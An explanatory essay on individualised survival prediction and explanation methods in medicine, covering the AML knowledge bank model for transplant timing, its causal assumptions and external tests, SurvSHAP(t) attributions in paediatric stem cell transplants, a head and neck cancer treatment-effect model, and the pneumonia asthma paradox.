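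The model can therefore give individual advice without a term for each combination of patient and treatment. But if a mutation made transplants less effective, a model without a term for that combination would miss it. Gerstung and colleagues calculate that most trials are too small to detect an interaction between a drug and a gene mutated in fewer than 20% of patients.

The model predicts survival better than the ELN risk groups, with a concordance index of 0.72 against 0.64. For 28% of patients, it still wrongly predicted whether they would be alive three years after diagnosis.

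### Two patients with "favourable" leukaemia

One of the patients in the knowledge bank was a 49-year-old man with mutations in three genes (NPM1, DNMT3A and IDH1) and normal chromosomes. The ELN rules put him in the favourable group, so doctors would not normally have recommended an early transplant. The model's predictions for three years after remission were:

| Outcome | Transplant kept for relapse | Transplant in first remission |
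|---|---|---|
| Alive in first remission | 37% | 63% |
| Alive after a relapse | 18% | 5% |
| Dead after a relapse | 41% | 23% |
| Dead without a relapse | 4% | 9% |
| *Alive in total* | *55%* | *68%* |

The 95% confidence interval for survival is 41% to 67% with a late transplant and 55% to 77% with an early one. The difference is 13 percentage points, with an interval of 3 to 24. This interval excludes zero even though the other two overlap, because both predictions use the same estimated effects of his age and mutations. An error in those estimates would tend to move both predictions in the same direction.

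The man had chemotherapy, relapsed after 1.2 years and died soon afterwards. His death doesn't prove that an early transplant would have been right, since the model also gave him a 32% chance of dying within three years if he had one.

For a 29-year-old woman with a chromosome change called t(8;21), which is also favourable under the ELN rules, the model predicted 86% survival with a late transplant and 88% with an early one. The interval for the difference runs from −3 to 7 points. With a late transplant, she had about a one in three chance of a relapse within three years, but the model predicted that two thirds of patients like her who relapsed would still be alive at three years. An early transplant would mainly have prevented relapses that doctors can often treat.

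These breakdowns explain the advice in a way that a list of influential mutations can't. The man's doctor can see that, for every 100 patients like him, the model predicts that early transplants would lead to 18 fewer deaths after a relapse but 5 more deaths without a relapse. A doctor who knows that he has a weak heart might think the predicted 9% risk of death without a relapse is too low. It is already well below the 20–25% that the paper cites for transplants in general, and if his true risk were 20%, almost all of the predicted benefit would disappear. But the breakdown can't show whether the model has estimated the effect of a transplant correctly.

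### Whose treatment would change

Gerstung and colleagues made the same comparison for 995 patients aged 18 to 60 who had reached first remission. For 124 of them (12%), the model predicted that an early transplant would raise three-year survival by more than 10 percentage points. Only 29 of these 124 were adverse risk under the ELN rules.

Guidelines suggest considering an early transplant for the 534 patients in the intermediate and adverse groups, but the model predicted a gain of less than 5 points for 302 of them (57%). In the favourable group, it predicted a gain of more than 5 points for 58 of 386 patients (15%). The researchers conclude that the model might change the treatment of up to a third of patients.

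Using the model would have a small effect on overall survival. The researchers estimate that three-year survival would rise from 60% to 61.3% if doctors gave early transplants to the same share of patients (30%) but used the model to choose them. Alternatively, survival could stay at 60% while the share of patients who have a transplant at any time falls from 44% to 35%. This would spare many people a dangerous treatment, which seems the better argument for the model.

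The advice is least reliable for patients with a small predicted gain. The researchers estimate that individual survival predictions are off by about 5 percentage points on average with 1,000 patients in the database, and would be off by about 2 with 10,000.

### What the comparison assumes

Each of the man's two survival figures is a prediction under a stated treatment, written as Sᴬ(t | x) in the first section. Researchers need three assumptions to estimate Sᴬ(t | x) from records of past patients.

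One assumption is that there is no unmeasured confounding, meaning that the data include everything that influenced both the choice of a transplant and survival. The knowledge bank records age and general fitness, but doctors may also have considered other things, such as lung disease or how well a patient had coped with chemotherapy.

The design of the trials helps here because the transplant decision for patients at intermediate risk depended on whether a relative had a matching tissue type. Siblings inherit their tissue types by chance, so patients with a matching sibling should be about as ill as those without one. Gerstung and colleagues call this a quasi-randomisation.

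But when they checked the model's advice against actual outcomes, they compared patients who had a transplant with patients who did not, whether or not a donor was available. A patient who had a donor but relapsed or became too ill before the transplant would have counted as a chemotherapy patient. Outcomes matched the model's advice in this check, but the group with a large predicted benefit included only 53 patients who had an early transplant and 60 who did not.

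The data must also include comparable patients on both treatments. In the main trial for younger adults, the protocol called for transplants in high-risk patients and in intermediate-risk patients with a matching relative. The rest had chemotherapy. Few patients with a leukaemia like the 29-year-old woman's would have had an early transplant, so the model probably had to estimate how a transplant would affect her from patients with other types of the disease.

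Finally, the treatment and its starting time must be well defined. "A transplant in first remission" could mean one after a month or after six months. "A transplant after relapse" is even less definite, since only about half of the patients who relapse have one. A calculation that assumes they all do would make waiting look better than it is.

### Emulating a target trial

Epidemiologists can avoid some of these problems by emulating a target trial. They first describe the randomised trial they would like to run, including who can enter, which treatments it compares and when follow-up starts. They then analyse existing records as if they came from that trial. For this decision, the trial might enrol patients on the day they reach remission and compare a transplant within four months with a transplant only after relapse.

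A patient who relapses in the second month could have been on either plan. Analysts can therefore put a copy of every patient in both groups and remove a copy once the patient's treatment no longer fits that group's plan. They then give more weight to the remaining patients who resemble those removed.

The previous section described 200 invented patients for whom a transplant after four months had no effect, although a simple comparison made it appear to raise two-year survival from 27% to 50%. In the emulated trial, all 200 start in the transplant group. Sixty die in the first four months. Of the other 140, 70 have a transplant, and the analysts remove the copies of the 70 who don't. The 70 who remain each count twice. Half of them are alive after two years, and these 35 count as 70 of the original 200, or 35%. The same calculation gives 35% for the chemotherapy group, so transplant no longer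 appears to improve survival.

The weights work only if, among patients with the same recorded data, those removed had the same prospects as those who remain. Emulation can correct the starting time and how analysts sort patients into groups, but it can't account for a doctor's unrecorded reasons for choosing a treatment.

Clinical trial data are better than ordinary hospital records for this purpose, because the patients met common entry criteria and were treated under a written protocol. But randomisation protects against bias only when comparing the treatments that were randomised. One of the German-Austrian trials randomised the addition of a drug, all-trans retinoic acid, but not the transplant. The patients in these trials were also well enough for intensive treatment, so the results may not apply to frailer people.

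### A second look at the code

Xu and Mansmann (2022), in *Validating the knowledge bank approach for personalized prediction of survival*, tried to rerun the published analysis, which has more than 5,000 lines of code. They reproduced only part of it. In that part, most differences from the published results were negligible, and the conclusions about prognosis still held.

Xu and Mansmann are more critical of the treatment comparison. The original researchers changed each patient's treatment entry and compared the two predictions, the procedure van Geloven and colleagues warned about. Xu and Mansmann argue that this confuses prediction with causal inference. They also found that the model used the length of the first remission as an input. Doctors can't know this when the remission begins, and patients who stay in remission longer have both more time to receive a transplant and better survival.

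Xu and Mansmann then refitted the model using only the 995 patients who were eligible for an early transplant. The original model had used all 1,540, including people who never reached remission. In the refitted model, the benefit of an early transplant disappeared for patients whose predicted three-year mortality on standard chemotherapy was below 40%.

This shows that the advice can depend on which patients the researchers include. It doesn't prove that the benefit was false, because the new version also assumes no unmeasured confounding. The 49-year-old man's predicted mortality with a late transplant was 45%, not far above the limit. The interval of 3 to 24 points around his benefit reflects the limited data and doesn't cover the choice of which patients to include.

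### Tests in other patients

In *Precision oncology in AML*, Bill, Mrózek and colleagues (2021) applied the model to 1,612 other adults with the disease. Its AUC for three-year survival was 0.80, compared with 0.71 for the 2017 ELN groups. The model predicted death without remission very well (0.86), death after relapse less well (0.70) and death in first remission poorly (0.60).

None of these patients had a transplant in first remission, so the test covered only the prognosis on chemotherapy, not the comparison of treatments. The low score for deaths in remission is still worrying, because a doctor deciding whether a transplant is worth the risk needs to know which patients are likely to die without a relapse. The model could hardly identify them even among patients who had only chemotherapy.

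*A personalized approach to guide allogeneic stem cell transplantation in younger adults* (Fenwarth, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) came closer to testing the advice. The data came from 656 patients under 60 in the French ALFA-0702 trial, some of whom had a transplant in first remission. The model again ranked patients better than the ELN groups did, with a concordance index of 0.69 against 0.63. The researchers also analysed how transplants affected survival, and combined the model with a test for remaining leukaemia cells to revise the ELN rule.

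However, the French trial did not randomise transplants either. According to *Clofarabine Improves Relapse-Free Survival of Acute Myeloid Leukemia in Younger Adults*, it randomised patients without a compatible donor to one of two chemotherapies. Xu and Mansmann consider it potentially dangerous to conclude from the model that higher-risk patients benefit from an early transplant, and they criticise Fenwarth and colleagues for accepting this conclusion.

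Treatment has also changed since the German-Austrian trials. *Real‐life challenges using personalized prognostic scoring systems in acute myeloid leukemia* compared the model's predictions with the outcomes of 167 patients in ordinary care. The model failed to predict survival for younger patients with adverse risk and for older patients with favourable risk, possibly because of new drugs and better transplant results. The model will underestimate the benefit of an early transplant if transplants have become safer, and overestimate it if new drugs prevent more relapses.

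*Integrating Genomic and Clinical Data in AML* (Duminuco, Vitale and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller test at a hospital in Catania. The researchers entered their patients' data into the model's public website and found moderate agreement between its predictions and what happened. Agreement was 0.52 after one year (29 patients) and 0.46 after three (23 patients), on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. These figures include only patients for whom the model gave a single outcome a probability of at least 50%, which leaves out the most uncertain cases. Most errors involved patients who were predicted to stay in first remission but relapsed and died. A doctor who trusted such a prediction might have postponed a transplant that the patient needed.

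### Newer models for particular times and treatments

Researchers can keep future information out of a model by fitting a separate one for each point where doctors make a decision, using only data recorded by then. Brady (2026) did this at Cardiff University in *Random Survival Forest Versus Elastic-Net Regularized Cox Regression for Survival Prediction*, with data from AML17, a British trial that enrolled about 3,000 patients. Brady fitted separate models for the first days after patients entered the trial and for the end of each of the first three stages of treatment.

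Brady compared random survival forests with Cox models that shrink or remove weak inputs. The forests had concordance indices of 0.68 or 0.69 at all four points, and the Cox models had 0.63 to 0.68. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty. At the last point, with 761 patients, the 95% interval for the forest was 0.56 to 0.81. The later models had more data on each patient but did not rank patients noticeably better.

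The Cardiff models predict survival under the treatment patients received in the trial, and the study doesn't compare treatments. Brady explained the forests with the shuffling method from the first section, which doesn't explain an individual patient's prediction or show what a transplant would change. Brady has not yet tested the models on patients outside AML17, but plans to do so using two later British trials.

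Other models cover a single treatment, such as one reported by hcn.health for venetoclax plus azacitidine, a drug combination milder than intensive chemotherapy. Its developers used data from 316 patients and tested it on 971 others at 87 community clinics. Its AUC for survival was 0.62, compared with 0.52 for the 2022 ELN risk groups, which experts had developed from patients on intensive chemotherapy. An AUC of 0.52 is barely better than guessing, so risk groups that work for one treatment can be almost useless for another.

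The difference between this model's prediction for a patient and that of a model for intensive chemotherapy would not be a treatment effect unless both models accounted for the frailty of the people who usually receive the milder drugs.

None of these studies tested prospectively whether patients live longer when doctors use a model to choose their treatment. Gerstung and colleagues say that their own data are not suitable for direct clinical use, partly for this reason. By a standard calculation, a trial of the knowledge bank in all patients would need about 22,000 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in survival from 60% to 61.3%. A trial that randomised early transplants only among patients like the 49-year-old man, with predicted survival of 55% and 68%, would need about 220 in each group. It would also directly test whether the model can identify the people who benefit.

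## Childhood stem cell transplantation: reading attributions that change over time

Stem cell transplants can cure children of leukaemia and inherited diseases of the blood and immune system, but some children die of the complications. In *Explainable Survival Modeling in Pediatric Hematopoietic Stem Cell Transplantation*, Siddiqui, Al-Musa and colleagues (2026) modelled survival after these transplants at the King Faisal Specialist Hospital in Riyadh. They explained the predictions with feature attributions that change over time, so a doctor can see how much each fact about a child raised or lowered predicted survival after one month, one year or five years. They conclude that these explanations are suitable for clinical communication.

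### Two models with different starting times

The study covers 839 children who had their first transplant between 2010 and 2016. About a third had cancer. Most of the others had immune disorders, bone marrow failure or inherited disorders of haemoglobin, such as thalassaemia. During follow-up, 236 children (28%) died.

A total of 101 children developed sinusoidal obstruction syndrome (SOS), a complication in which damage from the treatment blocks small blood vessels in the liver. Five-year survival was 45% for these children and 74% for the rest.

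Nobody knows on the day of a transplant whether a child will develop SOS, so a model that predicts survival from that day can't use SOS as an input. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore built separate models for two points in time, as Brady did for acute myeloid leukaemia. The day-0 model uses only age, type of disease, source of the stem cells and how well the donor matches. The day-100 model predicts subsequent survival for the 721 children who were alive and in contact with the hospital 100 days after the transplant. It adds two inputs, whether the child has had SOS and whether the child has had acute graft-versus-host disease, in which the donor's immune cells attack the patient's body.

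Statisticians call day 100 a landmark. Using it also prevents the immortal time bias that made adult transplants look beneficial, because every child in the analysis has survived to that day.

The day-100 model can't help parents decide whether their child should have a transplant. Of the 236 deaths, 121 came after day 100, so 115 children, or 14% of the whole group, had died by then. Parents need to know about that early risk, but the model covers only children who survived it. The model also relies on complications of the transplant, which aren't known when parents are deciding.

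The day-0 model can't show how long a child would live without a transplant, because every child in the data had one. Many children with thalassaemia live for decades on regular blood transfusions. A predicted survival of 90% after a transplant would be a poor reason to have one if 95% would survive on transfusions.

### How well the models predict

Siddiqui and colleagues compared a Cox model with random survival forests from two software packages, ranger and randomForestSRC. In their results, the three day-100 models rank children almost equally well, with concordance indices of 0.721 for the Cox model, 0.722 for ranger and 0.719 for randomForestSRC. Their abstract gives the same figure for the Cox model but 0.870 and 0.840 for the forests, which they conclude outperform it.

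The lower figures are more credible because the researchers used each tree to make predictions only for children whose data hadn't been used to build it. The higher figures may come from predictions for children the forests had already learned from, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

Both forests have a lower Brier score (about 0.10) than the Cox model (0.125). The score is the average squared gap between predicted survival and what happened, so lower is better. The paper doesn't state whether this comparison also left out the children used for training. One year after the landmark, the forests overestimated the risk for children with the highest predicted risks. Nobody has yet tested the models at another hospital.

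### Shapley values for two inputs

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a rule for fairly dividing a gain among the people who produced it together. SHAP applies this rule by treating a model's inputs as the people and its prediction as the gain.

Write v(K) for the model's average prediction when the inputs in the set K have this child's values and the other inputs vary as they do in a reference group. Now fill in the child's values one at a time. Each input changes the average prediction by some amount, which can depend on what came before it. The Shapley value of input j is its average change over all possible orders:

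φⱼ = (1 / p!) Σ [ v(Kⱼ ∪ {j}) − v(Kⱼ) ]

Here p is the number of inputs, the sum runs over all p! orders, and Kⱼ is the set of inputs that come before j in a given order.

Consider an invented child who has had a liver complication but received a favourable graft. Predicted survival is 0.70 with neither fact filled in, 0.50 with only the complication, 0.80 with only the graft, and 0.65 with both. There are two possible orders:

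| Order | Complication | Graft |
|---|---|---|
| Complication, then graft | 0.50 − 0.70 = −0.20 | 0.65 − 0.50 = +0.15 |
| Graft, then complication | 0.65 − 0.80 = −0.15 | 0.80 − 0.70 = +0.10 |
| *Average (Shapley value)* | *−0.175* | *+0.125* |

The two Shapley values add up to −0.05, the difference between the starting value of 0.70 and the child's prediction of 0.65. The day-100 model has six inputs, so there are 720 possible orders.

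A breakdown plot shows the steps for a single order, so each of the first two rows in the table would make one plot. According to the online lesson *Step 8. Shapley values and the Break-down plots*, the order comes from a rule of thumb that puts the inputs with the largest attributions first.

The rows differ because the inputs interact. The complication lowers predicted survival by 20 points when the graft is unknown, but only by 15 when the graft is favourable. Gosiewska and Biecek (2019), in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, give a more extreme case from a model of survival on the Titanic. The model predicted a 96% chance of survival for a two-year-old boy travelling in second class. Second class lowered the prediction by 7 points when they filled in his class before his age, but raised it by 48 points when they filled in his age first. The Shapley value for class was +24, which does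 not show that class mattered mainly because he was a child.

### Attributions along the survival curve

A survival model predicts a whole curve, so a single set of Shapley values can describe only one point on it. Krzyziński, Baniecki and colleagues (2022), in *SurvSHAP(t)*, repeat the calculation at each time t. The predicted curve is then the average curve of the reference group plus one curve for each input:

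S(t | x) = S̄(t) + Σⱼ φⱼ(t)

For the invented child, the complication might contribute −0.10 after one month, −0.175 after a year and about the same after five years. Because survival is cumulative, a flat curve after the first year would reflect the early deaths, with few added later, rather than continuing deaths from the complication.

Krzyziński and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 artificial patients, using one input that first helped and later harmed. In a random survival forest, the attribution for this input changed sign over time in 95% of patients. In a Cox model it never did, because a standard Cox model can't represent such a reversal. The method describes the model, so it would not have revealed the reversal to someone who had only the Cox model.

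The same test included an input of pure noise. Its attribution in the forest still changed sign in 48% of patients, and a doctor could mistake such a curve for a real effect that reverses over time. Langbein and colleagues also warn that SurvSHAP(t) curves for flexible models are often noisy, and that late follow-up times, when few patients are left, can add irrelevant detail.

### Patient #11

Siddiqui and colleagues explain the day-100 predictions for one child, patient #11, in detail. The child had a haemoglobin disorder and received bone marrow at age six from a fully tissue-matched donor. The child developed SOS but not graft-versus-host disease, and was still alive almost 11 years later.

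In the SurvSHAP(t) plot, SOS lowers predicted survival sharply soon after day 100, and its contribution then levels off. The diagnosis raises predicted survival the most, followed by the bone marrow graft and the absence of graft-versus-host disease. Age and donor match contribute little. The researchers write that the favourable contributions outweighed SOS, which fits the child's long survival.

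They also show a breakdown plot and an ordinary SHAP plot, and SOS is the largest unfavourable factor in both. But these two plots measure risk instead of survival, so the value for SOS is positive in them and negative in the SurvSHAP(t) plot. The caption of the SHAP plot states only that positive contributions shift the prediction "in one direction". A doctor comparing the plots could easily conclude that SOS had helped the child.

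### What a doctor can infer about this child

The attributions show only that, compared with the average prediction for the children in the study, the record of SOS lowered this forest's prediction for Patient #11 and the diagnosis raised it.

The attribution helps the doctor check the prediction. If it lists SOS but the child never had it, the doctor can see that someone entered the wrong data. The model records SOS only as "yes" or "no", but by day 100 the doctor can tell whether it was severe and whether the liver has recovered. If the liver has recovered fully, the true effect of SOS on this child's prospects may be smaller than the attribution suggests.

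The attribution for SOS may include the effects of iron overload and earlier liver disease, so it doesn't measure how much harm SOS itself caused. Children with thalassaemia often have liver damage before the transplant, because repeated transfusions overload the body with iron. This damage makes SOS more likely and can also shorten life by itself, but the model has no input for iron or earlier liver disease. Siddiqui and colleagues warn repeatedly that their plots don't show causes. But in the text they call the diagnosis and the graft "protective" and write of the "detrimental effect of SOS", which encourages readers to infer causes.

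Attributions also don't show how the prediction would change if one fact about the child were different. The researchers examined this separately by changing one input at a time and redrawing the child's predicted survival curve. Adding graft-versus-host disease lowered predicted survival more than SOS did, although SOS had the larger attribution.

Both results can be correct. In an additive model, the attribution of a yes-or-no input is its effect multiplied by the difference between the child's value (1 or 0) and the average value in the reference group. In the whole study, 12% of children had SOS and 26% had acute graft-versus-host disease. Suppose that SOS lowers predicted survival by 15 points and graft-versus-host disease by 20. For a child with SOS but without graft-versus-host disease, the attributions are

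SOS: −15 × (1 − 0.12) = −13.2 points

No graft-versus-host disease: −20 × (0 − 0.26) = +5.2 points

SOS gets the larger attribution because it is rare, so having it sets this child apart from the others. Most children avoid graft-versus-host disease, so avoiding it gets only a small attribution. A doctor who used the attributions to decide which complication to worry about would pick the wrong one, at least based on this model's predictions.

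The attributions also don't show whether the prediction is right, because they add up to the predicted survival whether or not it is accurate. The child's survival is only weak evidence that the prediction was accurate, since it would be unsurprising whether the true chance had been 60% or 90%. The paper describes no separate test group, so the researchers probably trained the forest on this child's own record, including the child's survival. As in the Brazilian leukaemia study, the researchers don't explain a prediction that turned out to be badly wrong.

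The positive attribution for bone marrow doesn't show that bone marrow was the best choice. Doctors often use umbilical cord blood when they can't find a well-matched donor, so children who receive it differ in other ways. In a Cox analysis of the Riyadh data, children who received cord blood died at 3.2 times the rate of those who received bone marrow. After the researchers accounted for diagnosis, donor match, age and SOS, the ratio fell to 1.7, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.9 to 2.9. Most of cord blood's apparent disadvantage was therefore linked to these other inputs.

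By day 100, the choice of graft is already fixed, as are the child's diagnosis, age, donor and past complications. None of the model's six inputs is a treatment the doctor could still choose, so no explanation of its predictions can show which treatment to choose.

### Correlated inputs and the choice of reference group

To calculate v(K), the software must fill in the inputs outside K. Most implementations take these values from other patients in the reference group, as if the inputs were independent. For Patient #11, this can produce a child with a haemoglobin disorder who received a transplant of their own cells, the type of transplant 93 children in the study had. Doctors would not normally treat an inherited haemoglobin disorder this way, because the child's own cells carry the defect. The forest was trained on few or no such children, but its predictions for them still affect the real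 child's attributions. Langbein and colleagues name this extrapolation as a source of biased SHAP values.

An alternative is to fill in only values that occur together in real patients, but then a feature can receive an attribution even if the model ignores it. For example, if nearly all cord blood came from mismatched donors, a poor donor match could receive a negative attribution because it would indicate that the graft was probably cord blood.

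The reference group matters even when the inputs are independent. The invented child's predicted survival is 65% in every row of this table:

| Reference group | Starting value | Complication | Graft |
|---|---|---|---|
| All children | 0.70 | −0.175 | +0.125 |
| Children with the complication | 0.50 | 0 | +0.15 |
| Children with a favourable graft | 0.80 | −0.15 | 0 |

All three explanations are correct answers to different questions. Siddiqui and colleagues compare Patient #11 with children who mostly had other diseases, including leukaemia. The parents might prefer a comparison with other children who had haemoglobin disorders. In that comparison, the favourable diagnosis would contribute nothing, and the explanation would look much bleaker even though the prediction was the same.

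### Whether agreement between methods increases confidence

Siddiqui and colleagues argue that the "convergence of these independent explanation families is itself informative". They mean that SHAP, breakdown plots and both forests give similar attributions for Patient #11, so the explanations are more likely to reflect stable features of the model.

However, SHAP and breakdown plots aren't independent. Gosiewska and Biecek prove that a Shapley value is the average of the breakdown contributions over all orders. If the model is additive, every order gives the same contributions, so the two methods must agree, however bad the model is. If a clerk had swapped the codes for "SOS" and "no SOS" in the training data, the forest would learn that SOS improves survival, and both methods would show this false effect.

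The agreement between the breakdown and SHAP plots for Patient #11 gives some information about interactions. If the contributions had depended heavily on the order of the variables, the two plots might have differed clearly. Breakdown plots for several orders would be a better check, because a single order can resemble the average by chance.

Agreement between the two forests is slightly stronger evidence because it makes the attributions less likely to be a quirk of one software package. But both forests learned from the same 721 children and the same six inputs, so they share any errors in the data and lack the same information.

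The two forests' importance rankings also differ more than the researchers suggest. Siddiqui and colleagues measured the importance of each input across all children by shuffling its values, and describe the rankings as highly concordant. Diagnosis, stem cell source and graft-versus-host disease are the top three inputs in both. But SOS comes last in ranger, with 6% of the importance of diagnosis, while in randomForestSRC it has 27% and ranks above donor match. The two forests have almost the same concordance index, so accuracy is no reason to prefer either ranking.

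SOS can rank last in importance across all children in the ranger model and still have one of the largest attributions for Patient #11. Only about one child in eight had SOS, so shuffling the values of this variable changes few records.

Methods that differ more can contradict each other. Langbein and colleagues used SurvSHAP(t) and SurvLIME, which fits a small Cox model around each patient, to explain the same forest's predictions for two women with breast cancer. The two methods' lists of important inputs generally matched only on tumour size and the number of affected lymph nodes. SurvLIME's small Cox model reproduced the forest's curves poorly, so SurvSHAP(t) probably described the forest better. Krzyziński and colleagues also found SurvSHAP(t) more accurate in simulations with Cox models, where they could work out the correct ranking of inputs. Its average rank correlation with that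 ranking was 0.92 and 0.75 in two datasets, against 0.76 and 0.45 for SurvLIME.

Disagreement between models is harder to resolve. Krzyziński and colleagues trained a Cox model and a forest on 299 patients with heart failure, and the two gave inconsistent attributions for the same patient, for example for platelet count. They suggest that a physician can decide through closer analysis which prediction is more adequate. A physician who knows of an error in the platelet measurement could do so, but one without such knowledge would tend to pick the model that matches what they already believe. Comparing both models' predictions with the outcomes of new patients would be a better way to choose.

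### Explaining a treatment effect: head and neck cancer

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the difference between treatments in *Individualized treatment recommendations for patients with locally advanced head and neck squamous cell carcinoma*. They used American cancer registry data on 7,376 patients, of whom 5,326 had chemotherapy with radiation and 2,050 had surgery followed by radiation, with or without chemotherapy. Avoiding surgery can preserve organs such as the voice box, so patients have a strong reason to want to know whether they need it.

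Their preferred model, BITES, is a neural network with one shared part and two separate parts. The shared part condenses each patient's data into a new set of numbers. Training pushes these numbers to have similar distributions in both treatment groups, so that the groups are easier to compare. (The paper describes this step as maximising the distance between the groups, which would do the opposite and is presumably a slip.) One of the separate parts then predicts survival with surgery, and the other predicts it without. The estimated treatment effect is the area between the two curves over five years:

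∫₀⁶⁰ [ S¹(t | x) − S⁰(t | x) ] dt

With t in months, this is the average number of extra months that patients like this one would live within five years if they had surgery. The model recommends surgery if the number is positive.

An explanation of this difference can look very different from an explanation of survival. In the first section, liver spread lowered survival equally under treatments A and B, while a gene variant reversed which treatment was better. These are the attributions for patient 4, who had both, with separate predictions for each treatment:

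| | Survival on A | Survival on B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the four patients | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Liver spread | −35 | −35 | 0 |
| Gene variant | −5 | +5 | −10 |
| *Patient 4* | *10%* | *20%* | *−10* |

A feature's attribution for the difference between two survival predictions equals the difference between its attributions for each, provided both use the same reference group. Liver spread contributes most to both predictions, but it contributes equally to each, so it cancels out. The gene variant, which received zero attribution in the model that ignored treatment, accounts for the whole recommendation.

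Zhang and colleagues didn't publish attributions of this kind. They applied SurvSHAP(t) to the model's output and found that the tumour's size and local spread influenced predicted survival most, followed by lymph node involvement, age and treatment. To explain the recommendations, they calculated how much more often the model recommended surgery for patients with a given feature than for patients without it, after weighting the two groups to be similar in other respects. For people over 60, the difference was 29 percentage points. This measure comes closer to answering the doctor's question, but it describes groups rather than individual patients and counts a predicted gain of one day the same as a gain of one year.

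The result is still only as reliable as the estimated treatment effect, which requires the same assumptions as the comparison of early and late transplants in adults, including no unmeasured confounding. The researchers suggest that older patients do better with surgery because chemotherapy becomes less effective with age. But surgeons usually operate on older people only if they are fit enough, and the model has no data on fitness or other illnesses. Older surgical patients may have lived longer because they were healthier to begin with, and balancing the groups on the recorded data can't correct for that.

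Another assumption is that similar patients received both treatments. Tonsil cancer raised the chance of a recommendation for surgery by 41 points, more than any other tumour site. Of the 1,453 patients with tonsil cancer, only 21 had surgery, and the model learned from about 15 of them, since the researchers kept 30% of patients for testing. The registry also lacks data on human papillomavirus, which causes many tonsil cancers and is linked to much better survival. If most of the 21 had tumours caused by the virus, surgery could look beneficial when it wasn't. The 95% confidence interval of 38 to 43 points doesn't reflect this problem, because it describes how often the model recommends surgery, not whether the recommendation is right.

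Zhang and colleagues checked the recommendations on 2,213 patients they had not used for training. After adjustment for recorded differences, patients whose treatment matched the model's recommendation lived 10.4 months longer over five years than the others. But doctors had chosen the treatments rather than assigning them at random, so unrecorded differences in health could distort this check in the same way they could distort the model.

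The size of the gain is also doubtful. The adjusted death rate was 16% lower among patients whose treatment matched the model's advice, but if that reduction were constant over time, it would add only two to three months of life over five years. When the researchers applied the same measures to American treatment guidelines, patients whose treatment followed them had a 13% lower death rate but lived 4.4 months less. The two measures can diverge if survival curves cross or if the adjustments differ, but a doctor can't tell from such results whether following the guidelines, or the model, would help a patient live longer.

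## Pneumonia and palliative radiotherapy: predictions shaped by past treatment

The best-known argument for readable models in medicine concerns pneumonia. In the mid-1990s, a large research project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die. Doctors could use such predictions to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk patients at home, which costs less and avoids the dangers of a hospital stay. One method produced simple rules, including a rule that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia than other patients.

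The pattern in the data was real, though doctors would find it odd because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. According to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other pneumonia patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have taken away the care that made these patients look low-risk.

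The historical treatment policy is the way doctors treated the patients in a model's training data. Van Geloven and colleagues call a prognosis based on that policy the risk "under current care". This prognosis may no longer be accurate once someone uses it to change the treatment.

### Finding and editing the asthma pattern

The most accurate models in the 1990s project were neural networks, which had an AUC of 0.86 on one set of data, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers still considered the networks too risky to use on real patients. They could have corrected a network for asthma, for example by retraining it without the asthma patients, but they feared that it had learned similar patterns that nobody could see. If pregnant women with pneumonia had also received more aggressive treatment, a network might have recommended sending them home. The researchers chose logistic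 regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could see the weight for asthma and change it.

Two decades later, Rich Caruana, who had worked on the original study, reanalysed part of the data with colleagues. They used a forerunner of the EBM, the type of model used in the Brazilian leukaemia study. The data covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (11%) died, and included 46 inputs such as age, blood tests and X-ray findings. The researchers trained their models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

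| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 |
| Additive model | 0.854 |
| Additive model with pairwise terms | 0.858 |

The readable models were at least as accurate as the opaque ones, though the differences were small. The best model has 46 single-input terms and ten pairwise terms. Its asthma term lowers the predicted risk, as the rule from the 1990s did.

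Caruana and colleagues suggest two ways to repair the model. An expert can delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Suppose asthma contributes −0.4 to the log-odds of death for a patient whose other data give her a 10% risk. These figures are invented:

| Contribution of asthma | Predicted risk of death |
|---|---|
| −0.4 (as learned) | 7% |
| 0 (term deleted) | 10% |
| +0.8 (term redrawn) | 20% |

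Deleting the term gives her the same predicted risk as a similar patient without asthma, which is still too low if asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The 20% may be closer to her risk without intensive care, but an expert would have to guess that number, because most patients with asthma in the data went to intensive care.

Removing asthma from the inputs and retraining the model could be worse than deleting the term. Caruana and colleagues warn that the other curves would change, because the inputs are correlated. The new model might instead predict a lower risk for patients who wheeze, and a doctor might not recognise this as the same problem.

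A repaired model can also look less accurate on test data. The patients with asthma in that data had the same intensive care, so about 7 in 100 of those like her would have died, and the repaired model's prediction of 20% would look far too high. Caruana (2022) notes that a model scores better on the test if it learns such patterns. He considers the unedited model good for health insurers but thinks it needs repair before anyone uses it for treatment decisions.

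### What the experts recognised and what they missed

The researchers noticed the asthma pattern because it contradicted what doctors know about asthma. They could explain it because they knew how hospitals treat pneumonia patients who have asthma. They couldn't have found this explanation in the model, because none of its 46 inputs records treatment.

The 2015 model's other findings are a better test of it than the asthma case, because Caruana and colleagues already knew about the asthma pattern. The model also lowered the predicted risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care, but wanted to investigate before editing the model's terms.

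The summary of a later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that the 1990s neural network had probably learned similar patterns about chest pain and heart disease without anyone knowing. The researchers chose logistic regression over the network, but it probably also had a visible weight for chest pain. If so, they could have seen the problem but didn't recognise it.

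Some patterns are unfamiliar but not obviously wrong. In the 2015 model, the risk of death jumps at about age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might explain the first jump, perhaps through changes in activity or health insurance. The second might arise because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or it might be an artefact of the model, and nobody can tell which from the curve alone.

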